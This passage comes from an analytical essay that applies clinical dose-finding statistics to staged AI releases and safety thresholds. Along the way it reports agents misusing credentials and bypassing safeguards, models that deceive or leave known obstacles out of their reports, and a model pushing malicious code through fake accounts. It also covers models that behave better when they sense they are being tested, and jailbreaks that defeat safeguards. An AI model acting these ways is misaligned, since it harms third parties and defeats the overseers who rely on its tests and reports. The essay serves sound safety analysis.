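By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. The evidence about Astra's abilities had become more worrying, but OpenAI judged that its safeguards had improved enough to compensate. A GLR for the release should therefore measure harm with the safeguards on, rather than the model's underlying abilities.

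Most of the published results compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of tests with that result. If there were 50, the GLR would reach 8 only for a target of about 4% or higher.

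OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the largest test, a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. These counts allow a proper calculation in the next table, which treats each flag as a harm event and assumes that Sol had the same number of tasks.

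| Target rate φ | GLR for Astra (34 flags) | GLR for Sol (73 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | over a trillion | about 700 |
| 0.1% | 78 | 1/19 |
| 0.05% | 1/2.25 | below one in a billion |

At a target of 0.1%, these results are strong evidence for widening access to Astra and moderate evidence for narrowing access to Sol. Halving the target turns the evidence against Astra, and doubling it clears both models easily. The number of tests is ample, so almost everything depends on φ, which OpenAI did not publish. (Similar tasks may also fail together, which would bring every GLR in the table closer to 1.)

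The flags also differ in seriousness. Socket lists cases in which Astra used a service credential to read private messages and altered a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, even though it had fewer flags overall.

OpenAI's comparison suggests a relative bar, under which a new model must behave better than the one it replaces. If customers would otherwise keep using Sol for the same tasks, switching them to a model with half as many serious flags should reduce harm. But customers may give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks, and its failures may do more damage. A relative bar also doesn't establish whether the old model was acceptable.

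OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a wider programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. Limiting access this way gave OpenAI a level between closing the model and opening it fully, which Anthropic had lacked in June.

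### Holding back GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Yonhap, 2026) linked the decision to mounting reports of AI agents going rogue. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

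This decision is closer to dose-finding than a suspension is, because OpenAI stopped before exposing the public to the next level. It also shows that missing the company's threshold can stop a release that would have brought in revenue. But outsiders don't know what the threshold was or how far the model fell short of it.

OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). OpenAI had also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and changed which high-risk requests it refuses. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting these problems plainly, but thinks it is losing ground because the scores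 are similar while the tests are becoming more misleading.

A rule that a new model must behave roughly as well as the last one released would fit both decisions, since GPT-6.1 would fail it and GPT-6.2 would pass. This is only an inference from two decisions, and OpenAI may have used other criteria. Under such a rule, the standard could slip gradually. If each version could have a harm rate 10% higher than the one before and still pass as "similar", the rate ten versions later could be 2.6 times the original. Clinical researchers call a comparable problem biocreep, in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was compared with. Keeping φ fixed across versions would prevent this.

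### What the written rules require

OpenAI's test for release under the Preparedness Framework is whether it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The framework doesn't define this as a rate or an amount of evidence, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from Astra's 34 flags without either breaking the rule. It does specify who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

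OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain to regulators how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The company still manages the most serious risks mainly through the Preparedness Framework, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. California's definition sets no probability.

OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it held back GPT-6.1. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Like a k2 below 1, this rule makes stopping the default. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as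 rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could include a GLR, but someone would still have to decide what value is enough.

Anthropic's scaling policy also relies on capability thresholds. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended stock market filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast gives the company time to prepare. Zhang's rule can't act on forecasts, because the GLR changes only when results come in.

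The US government issued its written policy, an executive order on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, on 2 June, ten days before the directive that suspended Fable 5. Among other things, the order set up a clearinghouse through which agencies handle information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote four weeks later that governments lacked an agreed standard for acting on jailbreaks, which suggests that the order had not supplied one.

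Anthropic still accepted a larger role for the government. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so they can run their own tests before a broad release. It also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Earlier testing would let Anthropic and the government argue about a finding like Amazon's before customers depend on the model, though it would not settle how much evidence is enough.

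### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a time-based threshold. Under the law he outlined, a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

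A waiting period is easy to check and hard to manipulate. A company can choose favourable tests or revise its estimate of a loss, but it can't complete a 60-day wait early. Like the ten-week observation period in TBCRC 024, the wait also gives slow harms time to appear.

However, waiting provides evidence only if somebody is testing the model or monitoring its use. If a company does neither for 90 days, the GLR is still 1. How much a company can learn depends on how many accounts use the model and for how long. If the target is one harm event per 1,000 account-weeks, reaching a GLR of 8 would require about 240 accounts for 60 days, or 160 accounts for 90 days, without an event. If the target is one per million account-weeks, it would require about 240,000 or 160,000 accounts over the same periods, far more than would normally use a model that is still internal to the company.

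A waiting period therefore works better as a minimum than as a substitute for k1. A company would have to keep testing after 90 days if it had not reached k1, and even if it reached k1 in a week, it would still have to wait to give slower harms time to emerge.

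## Does harm rise steadily as access widens?

A developer whose tests have reached k1 has evidence about the current access level but not the next. The developer must therefore assume that the next level will be only slightly worse when widening access, and that the level below is safer when narrowing it. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for a single cancer drug. For AI systems, they hold fairly well when wider access means more of the same use, but they can fail when it brings in new users, tools or models.

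### Two separate assumptions

Monotone harm is the assumption that the event rate never falls as access widens. A second assumption is that the rate rises in small steps. Rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 30% at successive levels of access meet the first assumption but not the second, while rates of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.3% change in small steps but aren't monotone.

| Decision | Needs monotone harm? | Needs small steps? |
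|---|---|---|
| Judge the current level | No | No |
| Widen access by one level | No | Yes |
| Narrow access by one level | Yes | No |
| Close a level and every level above it | Yes | No |

Zhang's single-dose GLR uses only the counts at the current level, so it is valid for that level whatever the harm rates at other levels. But even a GLR of 32 at level three gives no evidence about level four. If harm never falls as access widens, level four's rate could still be anywhere between level three's rate and 100%. The joint GLR doesn't help, because it uses results from lower levels to judge the current one.

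If the rate of harm never falls as access widens, then narrowing access won't raise it, but may not lower it either. For example, if an agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages, going back from all customers to a small pilot exposes fewer people but may leave the rate of harm among them unchanged.

Zhang's first set of simulations, which compared the GLR rule with other interval designs, largely met both assumptions. No dose in that set had a true rate above 2.5 times the target, and with six doses, φ = 0.25 and γ = 2, neighbouring doses differed by about seven percentage points on average. Because a rate cannot exceed 100%, a dose in a cancer trial can exceed a 25% target by at most a factor of four, while an access level can exceed a 0.1% target by a factor of up to a thousand.

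### More of the same use

The case for a steady rise is strongest when a wider release only adds more queries of the same kind. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm event rises gradually with the number of queries, from 0.1% after 1,000 to 63% after a million.

Real queries vary in risk, which makes forecasting harder. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small tests using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, and a single answer would almost never reveal the problem. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger release will probably include queries with higher probabilities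 than any in the tests.

One forecasting method is to measure the elicitation probability p for each test query, convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. Extending the line to larger numbers of queries gives the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line.

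Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. The probability rises smoothly, but it grows about 17,000-fold from 100 queries to 100,000.

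Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

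These results support a steady rise in harm over two or three orders of magnitude, as long as the new queries resemble the old ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their method is therefore much better suited to expanding access from 1,000 users to 10,000 similar ones than to opening it from vetted users to the public.

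Repeating the same query raises the risk of a harmful answer gradually. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but the ranking reversed after 1,000 tries per request, and Qwen's figure at 10,000 tries was 64%. A developer who compares two access levels with a small test could likewise misjudge which is safer under heavy use. The paper also reports that innocent rewording could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the added risk may not be small even when the new users are ordinary ones.

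### A jump that lower levels can't reveal

Two hypothetical releases have the same harm rates per session at their first three levels.

| Level | Gradual ladder | Ladder with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm events in the first 1,000 sessions at level 4 | 0.4 | 50 |

With φ = 0.001, the first three levels are tolerable on both ladders. Any set of results from those levels is equally probable on either ladder, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many tests the developer runs. A higher k1 therefore delays the move to level four without providing any evidence about that level.

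But the developer can control the size of the first round at the new level. A round of 60 sessions on the ladder with a jump would produce three harm events on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. A single event in 60 sessions gives a GLR of about 1/6.6, enough to narrow access with k2 = 2. On the gradual ladder, the same round would narrow access needlessly only about 2.4% of the time. A small first round can therefore catch a jump with little risk of needless narrowing, if harm appears quickly and a few events are tolerable.

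Neither condition is certain, as two drug trials showed. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the antibody TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. Per kilogram of body weight, the dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction, followed by organ failure, though all survived. This was the trial's lowest dose, so no earlier human dose could have revealed the danger. Investigators now often give a new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the others, which could have reduced the number harmed in London from six to one.

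A short wait would not have revealed the danger of BIA 10-2474, a drug researchers tested in Rennes in January 2016. At first, 84 healthy volunteers took it without a serious reaction, in single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days. Six more then took 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the fifth day and later died, and others in the group developed neurological symptoms.

Even if all 84 had taken the same dose, their clean results would have given a GLR of only 2.3 for a target of 1%. The doses also could not be ranked in a single order. Fifty milligrams a day was less than a single dose of 100 mg, but added up to more over several days. Tests of single sessions could mislead an AI developer in the same way if an agent's risk builds up over days of continuous work.

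### Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

Developers often widen access and change the model at the same time, so a sudden gain in ability can cause a sudden rise in harm. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Google's LaMDA models also improved suddenly, but at 68 billion, so the threshold for one family of models would not have predicted the threshold for the other.

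Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two such scoring methods. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right then goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, or used enough test questions to measure low scores accurately, GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looked smooth.

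This argument offers little reassurance for a release decision, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. If a cyberattack has ten steps and a model's success rate at each rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 35%. But a developer who measures success at each step can see the ability growing before complete attacks become common.

Later work found that some jumps remain when scoring is improved. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting points. On an addition task, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that hadn't. The probability of learning the method rose gradually with model size, even though performance could jump within a single series of models. The clusters remained when they replaced all-or-nothing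 accuracy with a continuous measure of error. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe could therefore get an ability that the previous version lacked.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others it jumped, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes forecasting performance on particular tasks as a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models which predict text equally well have the same abilities, but that those abilities can be hard to know in advance.

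Anthropic saw a large jump in its models' ability to exploit software flaws in 2026. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the jump a "step-change" over earlier models. Epoch AI cautions that finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, so a large gain in one need not mean an equal gain in the other.

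All these jumps are between models, not between audiences. A developer can avoid combining such a jump with a wider release by keeping the same model when it widens access, and by treating a new model as a separate level with its own small first round.

### Levels that nobody can rank

It isn't always clear which of two access levels is riskier. In June, Anthropic gave the public a model with strong safeguards and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer. Suppose one vetted user in 10,000 would attempt an attack and the weaker safeguards let half of those attempts through, which makes one successful attacker per 20,000 users. If one member of the public in 100 would attempt an attack and the strong safeguards let 0.1% through, the public release is safer, at one per 100,000. If they let 1% through, it is more dangerous, at one per 10,000. The order depends on a failure rate that the developer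 may know only roughly.

Doctors who test two drugs together have the same difficulty. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical phase I dose-finding design with adaptive shrinking boundaries*, explain that toxicity should rise if one drug's dose goes up and the other's stays the same. If one dose goes up and the other goes down, nobody knows whether toxicity will rise or fall. Statisticians call this a partial order. The most common solution is to fix one drug's dose and vary the other. An AI developer could similarly keep the safeguards fixed while admitting more users, but would then never test wider access combined with stronger safeguards, which companies often want.

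*A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* (Barnett, George and colleagues, 2024) describes five other designs that search the whole grid of dose combinations. None lets investigators raise both doses at once. The two-drug version of BOIN changes one dose at a time, while two of the others also let investigators raise one dose while lowering the other.

For an AI release, the grid might have three audiences (vetted users, paying customers and the public) and three strengths of safeguard. If paying customers with medium safeguards have far too many harm events, the developer closes that combination and the three others that are at least as open in both respects. The developer can still consider access for the public with strong safeguards, or for vetted users with weak ones. With a single ladder, the developer would also have closed either of these options if it ranked above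 the combination that failed.

One of the five, the PIPE design, estimates the boundary between tolerable and intolerable combinations. The next table gives a hypothetical example with only four combinations.

| Combination | Probability that its rate is above φ |
|---|---|
| Vetted users, strong safeguards | 0.1 |
| Public, strong safeguards | 0.3 |
| Vetted users, weak safeguards | 0.6 |
| Public, weak safeguards | 0.8 |

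Only six boundaries are consistent with the partial order. For each boundary, investigators take the probability that each combination falls on the side where the boundary puts it, and multiply these probabilities together. The boundary that treats only the two combinations with weak safeguards as intolerable has the highest product, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30. Investigators then assign the next group to a combination close to that boundary. They don't have to decide whether the public with strong safeguards ranks above or below vetted users with weak ones.

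In simulations by Barnett and colleagues, designs of this kind found the right combination about as often as designs that fit a curve, and were safer in several scenarios. But Li and colleagues warn that the two-drug BOIN can treat too many patients at toxic doses when the starting combination is already close to toxic. Partial-order designs also still assume that raising the dose of one drug alone never reduces toxicity, which is part of the monotone assumption. The AI version would have to assume that admitting more users under the same safeguards never reduces harm.

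### When wider access prevents harm

The assumption that harm rises steadily as access widens can fail for a system that finds software flaws, because giving more defenders access may get more flaws fixed. In a hypothetical example, widely used software has 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers with other tools exploit 1% of the unfixed ones each month. The table shows the situation after a few months at each level of access.

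| Who has access | Flaws fixed | Share of the rest exploited each month | Flaws exploited each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 50 defenders | 3,000 | 1% | 70 |
| 500 defenders | 6,000 | 1% | 40 |
| The public | 8,000 | 5% | 100 |

Harm falls over the first two steps and rises at the last, when attackers also get the system. If a bad result among the 500 defenders led the developer to cut access back to 50, existing repairs would remain, but new ones would come more slowly.

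The benefit depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries. If software maintainers fix a tenth as many flaws, 500 defenders reduce the monthly number only from 100 to 94, and a public release raises it to 460. In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview's exploits worked only against old copies because the browser's developers had patched all the flaws in the next version. But the 181 working exploits show what an attacker with the same model could have done if those flaws had still been open.

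Zhang's rule misses this benefit because it counts harm events among the system's users, and an attack that a repair prevents never appears in that count. A developer could account for the benefit by including the lost protection in C, the loss from narrowing access needlessly. This raises k2, so narrowing access requires stronger evidence.

### Testing the next level in a closed setting

The most direct way to look for a jump in harm is to simulate the next level of access before real users reach it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did something similar for new models. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Forecasts were generally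 within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Suppose the limit, φ, had been 10 per 100,000. Two cases in 100,000 simulated replies would give a GLR of about 119, which is strong evidence that the model met the limit, although its real rate was more than three times as high. More simulated replies would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion, because the error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. A stricter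 limit for closed tests gives some protection. If it had been 1 per 100,000, the same two cases would have counted against the release.

Williams and colleagues' method puts a new model into old conversations, whereas widening access usually puts the same model in front of new users or gives it new tools. They warn that their results do not show that the method is robust to sudden jumps in what a model can do. In one comparison relevant to a change of users, they replaced recent private conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. This suggests that the steps between groups of ordinary chat users are fairly small, but it does not show the same for the step from ordinary users to attackers.

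New tools are harder to imitate, because a real test could delete files or send messages. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, based on the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. When another model was asked which of two runs was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A developer could use such a simulator to test the next level's tools without letting the agent act on live systems.

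Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of rare harms by altering the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an event. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Because the results are weighted, Zhang's formula no longer applies directly. The estimate also covers only the requests that the developer thought to include.

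### Rules that don't need a ladder

A developer can also test each access level separately, without assuming that harm rises as access widens. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues developed two methods for choosing an AI system's settings, such as how confident it must be before it acts. Only one of the methods requires harm to move in only one direction as a setting changes.

Conformal risk control, from 2022, assumes that loosening a setting never turns a failed example into a success. If x of n examples fail, the method uses (x + 1)/(n + 1) as a cautious estimate of the failure rate and picks the loosest setting that keeps this estimate within the limit. For a limit of 0.001, 999 examples without a failure are enough. The method guarantees the limit only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the failure rate of a particular chosen setting can still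 exceed it.

The guarantee may not hold if harm is not monotone. Suppose 20 settings each have a true failure rate of 0.002 and fail on unrelated examples. Each setting has a 13.5% chance of passing 999 examples without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. If harm were monotone, settings with equal failure rates would fail on the same examples, so testing more of them would not raise the chance that at least one passes.

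Learn then Test, from 2021, avoids the assumption that harm rises steadily as access widens. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is above the limit, and it approves the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. It also corrects for the number of settings. With four access levels, a failure-rate limit of φ = 0.001 and a 5% chance of approving any bad level, the simplest correction allows a 1.25% chance per level. Each level then needs 4,380 tests without a failure to be approved.

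If the developer fixes the order of levels in advance and stops at the first one that fails, each level can be tested at the full 5% error rate and needs only 2,995 observations. This version doesn't assume that harm rises with access either. A badly chosen order may keep an acceptable level closed, but it doesn't increase the chance of approving an unacceptable one.

The method still needs data from every level it approves. If the levels are confidence cut-offs, a developer can calculate the results at each one from the same set of labelled examples. This is much harder when the levels are audiences, because there are no records of how the public will use a system before they have it. The developer would have to test level four in simulations, then in a small first round with real users.

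## What if test results mislead, or a step back cannot undo the harm?

Simulations and small first rounds are useful only if a system behaves in them as it will in wider use. Investigators in a cancer trial can mostly assume this, because a drug's toxicity doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. They can also mostly assume that a 100 mg dose is always the same amount, that side effects usually appear soon enough to guide the next decision, and that lowering the dose ends exposure to the higher one. All four assumptions can fail for an AI system. The GLR formula would still produce a number, but it may have little to do with the decision.

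### When the system recognises the test

AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) is a Chinese news report on it. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

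Many tests are easy for models to spot. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and say which came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a similar task with 746 records. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

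If a system causes less harm in tests than in real use, more testing raises the GLR without making it better evidence about real use. Suppose the tolerable harm rate, φ, is 0.001, and the system's harm rate is 0.0001 in tests but 0.003 in real use. A typical result would be one harm event in 10,000 tests, which gives a GLR of about 810. Ten events in 100,000 tests would give a GLR above 10²⁸. Both GLRs are correct for the tests, but the harm rate in real use is still three times the tolerable rate.

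### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test need not act on that recognition, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats the two separately. It cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. It also cites a 2026 finding that models which mention being in a test mostly behave much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

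More recent models may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in November that gave two versions of Anthropic's public model a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws.

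A change of that size, from one sentence in the model's instructions, can decide whether the model passes or fails. If cheating counts as a harm event, φ is 20% and there are 100 runs with each version of the instructions, the model passes with 7 events (a GLR of about 780) and fails with 34 (about 1/210).

An experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, points to the same conclusion. Researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect of such interventions varies between models in both direction and size.

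Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests if they think nothing real will follow. This is dangerous when they are wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

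Nobody has settled how much of the recent improvement in test results comes from models recognizing that they are being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like these, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

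### A ceiling on what tests can show

A developer can allow for this uncertainty with one more number. Let m be the chance, judged beforehand, that an unsafe system of this kind would behave perfectly in every test. An unsafe system can then complete n clean tests either because it behaves well in tests or because it is lucky. If its rate is φ, and the alternative is a system that never causes harm, the likelihood ratio for safety is

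ratio = 1 ÷ [m + (1 − m)(1 − φ)ⁿ]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to nothing and the ratio approaches 1/m.

| Clean tests at φ = 0.001 | Ordinary GLR | Ratio if m = 1% | Ratio if m = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,079 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 3,465 | 32 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 99.6 | 10.0 |
| Any larger number | No limit | Below 100 | Below 10 |

If m is 10%, no amount of testing could reach the k1 of 12.5 from the earlier example. The developer would have to make the tests more like real use, which lowers m, or collect evidence from real use.

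Replaying real conversations is one way to lower m. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, three signs of test awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The forecasting errors mostly had other causes, such as differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

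A developer can also check how often the model mentions being in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in safety tests and real traffic, except in a jailbreak test. The report cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports this. All six open models in that study had internal signals that separated tests from real conversations, but those signals barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

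The ceiling applies only to good results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. A developer could therefore narrow access on test results alone, but require results from real use as well before widening it. This would sometimes narrow access needlessly, because some models misbehave only when they reason that nothing is at stake.

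### Changes at a fixed access level

An AI access level can keep its name while the model and safeguards behind it change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes releases to the same two audiences as before, the public and vetted organisations. But the model was new and at least as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, and the public version's safeguards let users search source code for vulnerabilities. Account-weeks with Fable 5 are therefore weak evidence about the new model with those safeguards.

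The risk can also change without any action by the developer. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Once someone posts such a jailbreak online, other attackers can use it without spending hours finding one themselves.

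Even the rate of ordinary misbehaviour changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from that model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

A long good record delays the response to such a change. Suppose φ is 0.001, k2 is 2, and an access level has had five harm events in 10,000 account-weeks. Then someone publishes a bypass, and the harm rate jumps to 0.005 per account-week. If the developer keeps adding new data to the old total, the GLR typically doesn't fall to 1/2 until the twelfth new harm event, about 2,400 account-weeks later.

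If only the latest 1,000 account-weeks counted, three events would be enough to narrow access. A system with a steady rate of 0.0005, half the target, has a 1.4% chance of three or more events in any given 1,000 account-weeks, so a busy service would have frequent false alarms. The window is also too short to support widening at k1 = 8, because 1,000 event-free account-weeks give a GLR of only 2.72.

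Since the 1950s, factories have used a better method called the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The inspector keeps a running likelihood ratio for a bad rate over a good one, and resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The reset prevents a good record from hiding a later change. With 0.005 as the bad rate and 0.0005 as the good one, each harm event multiplies the ratio by 10 and each clean account-week multiplies it by about 0.9955.

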